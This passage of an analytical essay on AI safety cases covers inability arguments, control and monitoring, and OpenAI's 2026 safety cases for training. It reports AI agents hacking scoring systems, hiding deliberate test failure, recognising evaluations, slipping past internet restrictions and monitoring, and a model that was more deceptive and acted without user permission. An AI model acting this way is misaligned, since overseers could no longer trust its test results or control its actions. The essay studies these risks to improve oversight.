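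Buhl and colleagues compared safety cases with specific rules and thought safety cases suited the AI industry better. Experts do not know which precise actions would make a model safe, so rules could lock in poor practices. Developers also know more than regulators, are few in number, and can afford the cost. Buhl and colleagues would still use specific rules in better-understood areas, and would let regulators turn lessons from safety cases into rules for later models of similar capability.

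Buhl and colleagues wrote that if developers have an incentive to get round the regulator's aim, it is unclear whether rules or safety cases are easier to "game". Rules may leave loopholes and gaps, while a reviewer's subjective judgement may sometimes let an inadequate safety case through. The question is important because three of the group, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, also assumed in *From Principles to Rules* that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The earlier calculation with checklists and reviewers suggests that the answer depends mostly on how good the reviewers are. Buhl and colleagues seem to agree, since they warned that using safety cases may be inadvisable unless someone builds the capacity to review them and settles the methods for writing them.

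Companies had begun to adopt the idea by 2025. Anthropic's scaling policy that year called for an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

### An inability argument, claim by claim

Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to use an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the dangerous thing. They sketched one but did not claim that it would be sound. The example below covers only cyberattacks. It takes its scope and objective from their sketch, and its first measurement from METR's lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other figures are invented.

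- Scope: one model, open to anyone with a free online account. The developer must write a new case after a year's expected gains from better prompts and tools, or after further training that uses more than 10 per cent of the original computation.
- Objective: a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- Claim 1: a model cannot cause such an event by cyberattack unless it can do attack tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours.
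  - Evidence: a panel of security experts.
- Claim 2: the model's time horizon on such tasks is 11 hours.
  - Evidence: a set of test tasks with automatic marking.
- Claim 3: the model did as well as it could in the tests.
  - Evidence: testers tried several prompts and tools, and its written reasoning shows no deliberate failure.
- Claim 4: better prompts and tools will at most triple the time horizon within the scope.
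  - Evidence: trends in earlier models.
- Conclusion: the horizon will stay below 33 hours, so the model cannot cause the event.

The objective is a probability, but none of the claims includes one. By the rule of three, showing a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million from experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event, so the developer has to argue that the model lacks the capability entirely. Meeting the probability objective therefore depends entirely on the experts' 40-hour threshold. Buhl and colleagues regard choosing thresholds as a core challenge for these arguments, and the methods for setting them as relatively early-stage.

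The findings above damage the rest of the argument at different points.

| Finding | Where it breaks the argument | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol | Claim 2 | At 270 hours the model is far over the line before anyone improves it |
| OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified | Claim 2 | Correct attacks that the marking program rejects would lower the measured horizon |
| Covert actions in the Apollo Research and OpenAI study | Claim 3 | A low score may be a choice |
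| Apollo's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 | Claim 3 | Finding no sign of deliberate failure tells the reviewer little |
| The attack on Hugging Face | The scope | The harm happens during testing, before the case applies |

Claim 2 is fragile even without the extreme figure. Because the developer allows for a threefold improvement, the conclusion fails if the horizon starts above 13.3 hours. A modest change in how the testers treat cheating could raise the horizon that far, and a reviewer who sees only "11 hours" wouldn't know that the testers had to make that choice.

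If an agent gets its mark by breaking into the scoring system, it has shown some of the ability that Claim 2 denies. A cautious developer would therefore count the run as a success when assessing that claim, or at least report it separately. Counting cheating as failure makes more sense on a programming test, because a model that cheats there hasn't written the program.

A 50% success rate is also an odd threshold for claiming that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds half the time on 11-hour tasks may still complete a 40-hour task once in 20 attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. To support the claim, testers would need to measure the success rate on 40-hour tasks over many attempts, which takes more time and money than most tests.

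Claim 3 is the hardest to repair. Testers can improve prompts and fix marking programs, but they can't tell a model that hides deliberate failure well from one that can't do the task. Comparing results across tests is a partial check. Reviewers should be suspicious if a model does very well at ordinary programming but badly at closely related attack tasks. This isn't proof, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse such tasks, and refusals also lower its score.

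### Arguments for models that could do harm

An inability argument fails once a model becomes capable enough, and OpenAI has already reached that point for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, and in September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability.

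Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework, which Buhl and colleagues draw on, lists three other arguments. A developer can argue that control measures around the model prevent it from causing serious harm (control), that the model could cause harm but reliably does not (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause harm (deference). Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that none of the three yet had well-established methods.

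Trustworthiness arguments are the most vulnerable to evaluation awareness because they rest on how the model behaves, and good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Deference arguments raise the same problem for the AI that does the checking. Control arguments depend less on the model's good intentions, but their tests still have to be realistic enough for the model to try its best.

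### Cases written at the end

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the AI version of the safety case from the viewpoint of traditional safety engineering. All three work at the University of York, and Habli also co-wrote the review that found the evidence for safety cases weak.

Their main complaint is that most work on AI safety cases covers only the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas engineers in established industries start the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. In effect, AI developers argue that a model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. The critics argued that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made particular choices throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence.

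Advocates of AI safety cases cite their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argued that this experience no longer supports the AI version if it leaves out the practices those industries rely on. They also criticised a template from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which includes a claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The template supports the claim directly with test evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. In the fuel-line example, the same gap let the overflowing tank go unnoticed. Feakins and colleagues feared that such cases could become paper safety.

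Buhl and colleagues had partly anticipated the complaint. They described a safety case that developers start during design and use to choose safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. After release, developers would track whether the safeguards worked as well as estimated in the case, and rewrite the case after a serious surprise, such as a new way to get past them. Feakins and colleagues acknowledged this passage but thought it brief.

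A stronger objection is that developers understand AI models less well than engineers understand aircraft. An engineer who thickens a wing spar knows roughly how much strength it adds. Buhl and colleagues noted that even developers do not understand how their models work in that way, so a record of careful training decisions is weaker evidence than a record of careful wing design. For many risks, late tests are the best evidence available, though they may still be poor. Developers could still record what they rewarded the model for during training and how often it exploited the grading, which would help a reviewer judge whether to believe Claim 3.

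The Hugging Face attack supports the complaint about timing. It happened during an evaluation, so a safety case for deployment would have come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) observed that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. The institute proposed to work with industry on best practice and did not seek to impose requirements.

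### Whether arguing for safety spoils the reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has objected to the safety case format itself. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they damage the reasoning of those who write them, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson similarly argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find support for that conclusion. This problem may be worse in AI, where tests are easy to repeat.

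Feakins and colleagues replied that the format, properly used, is a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies more to the AI version than to the original. This seems too generous, because the Nimrod's safety case belonged to the original tradition and had the same fault. Buhl and colleagues give a better reply, that writing out an argument makes its assumptions visible, so a reviewer can attack them. In the worked example, a list of test results would not have revealed that everything depended on a 40-hour line. The benefit comes from the reviewer, though, so a developer that writes a case only for its own managers may get the bias without anyone challenging its assumptions.

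In November 2026 the debate turned to whether safety cases should control the speed of AI development. Under one popular proposal, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and halt development until it had answered their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, gave several reasons against it:

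- Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore fall back on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let work continue.
- Blocking deployments ignores other dangers, such as thieves who steal a company's methods before it releases anything.
- Companies would have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, such as cyber evaluations.
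- Regulators or auditors could favour some companies over others, because there would be no clear standard to hold them to.

He expected the result to be "safetywashing", with companies carrying on dangerously under a stamp of approval.

In response to the first point, Buhl and colleagues argue that if nobody can write an adequate safety case for a dangerous model, nobody should deploy it, and the requirement is working as intended. The disagreement is over whether a reviewer would actually refuse approval. Norway's regulator let Eni start production at Goliat on the basis of a presentation, and nobody stopped the Nimrod's safety case. Those examples favour Westover's prediction, though HSE does make offshore operators justify and improve their cases.

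Westover's short-term alternatives are prescriptive rules. One would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research and development, and another would cap the computing power they spend on that work. An inspector can check a model's date much more easily than a safety argument. The rules would still need firm definitions, because a company could call a new model an update to an old one. Westover does not claim that such rules measure risk. Ideally, he would have a competent body continuously weigh the whole situation, but he thinks nobody could agree on such a body or write it into law.

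### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had just paused work on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

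According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to review training data, penalise models that exploit the grading, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor agents live with a system that can pause a run automatically. They would also track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels at which a run must stop. The guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company, which is almost the reverse of the gap Feakins and colleagues criticised.

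The limit on how often a model recognizes a test is an outcome metric, so Goodhart's law applies to it. If developers train a model to keep the count low, the easiest thing for it to learn may be to leave that recognition out of its written reasoning. Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders are not supposed to see the model's reasoning. This gives partial protection, because training then cannot directly reward reasoning that merely looks innocent. Someone outside the training team would have to confirm that a developer follows that rule.

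The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists further parts of the proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Staff would record dissents and imagine in advance how the run might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve it. He thinks the full list, if OpenAI carried it out, would be far ahead of current practice but still short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants a model's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when safeguards stop it, which would turn blocked attempts into precursor events.

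The three people who approve a run all work for OpenAI. The company restarted training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines, and announced the restart on 23 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI had cut off internet access and set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Eni and Equinor had similarly told Norway's regulator that they had corrected problems.

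By then OpenAI had reported one clear refusal, which concerned a release and not a training run. It abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and tended to push ahead without the user's permission. An OpenAI executive later told British MPs that the model "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered the decision as evidence that the company takes safety seriously.

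The decision is evidence that internal tests can stop a product, at some cost to the company. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that deceives its customers is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do when commercial and safety interests conflict. The tests also caught a model that misbehaved during testing, and they can't show how many models would behave well until release and misbehave afterward.

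By November, OpenAI reported that it had moved from proposing safety cases to using them. Under the process described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and from there to the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This resembles the arrangement for the Nimrod, where the same organisation commissioned and accepted the safety case.

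OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to work inside the company and independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, discussions with employees and publication of findings. Similar protocols would have considerably improved the Nimrod review. OpenAI still decides where the assessors can work, however. No outside body appears to have publicly accepted or rejected a complete safety case for a frontier model by early December 2026, so nobody can yet say how often a bad one would be accepted.

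Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a rule for when a safety case should be required. Common standards would set limits on capability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models crossed each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, reports that OpenAI prefers to base the limits on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the text that comes next, together with other evaluations. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

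Perplexity is attractive because it is simple to calculate and does not require the model to do anything dangerous. But outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore use reasoning to make a model much more capable while its perplexity hardly changed, and would not have to write a safety case until the other evaluations detected the gain.
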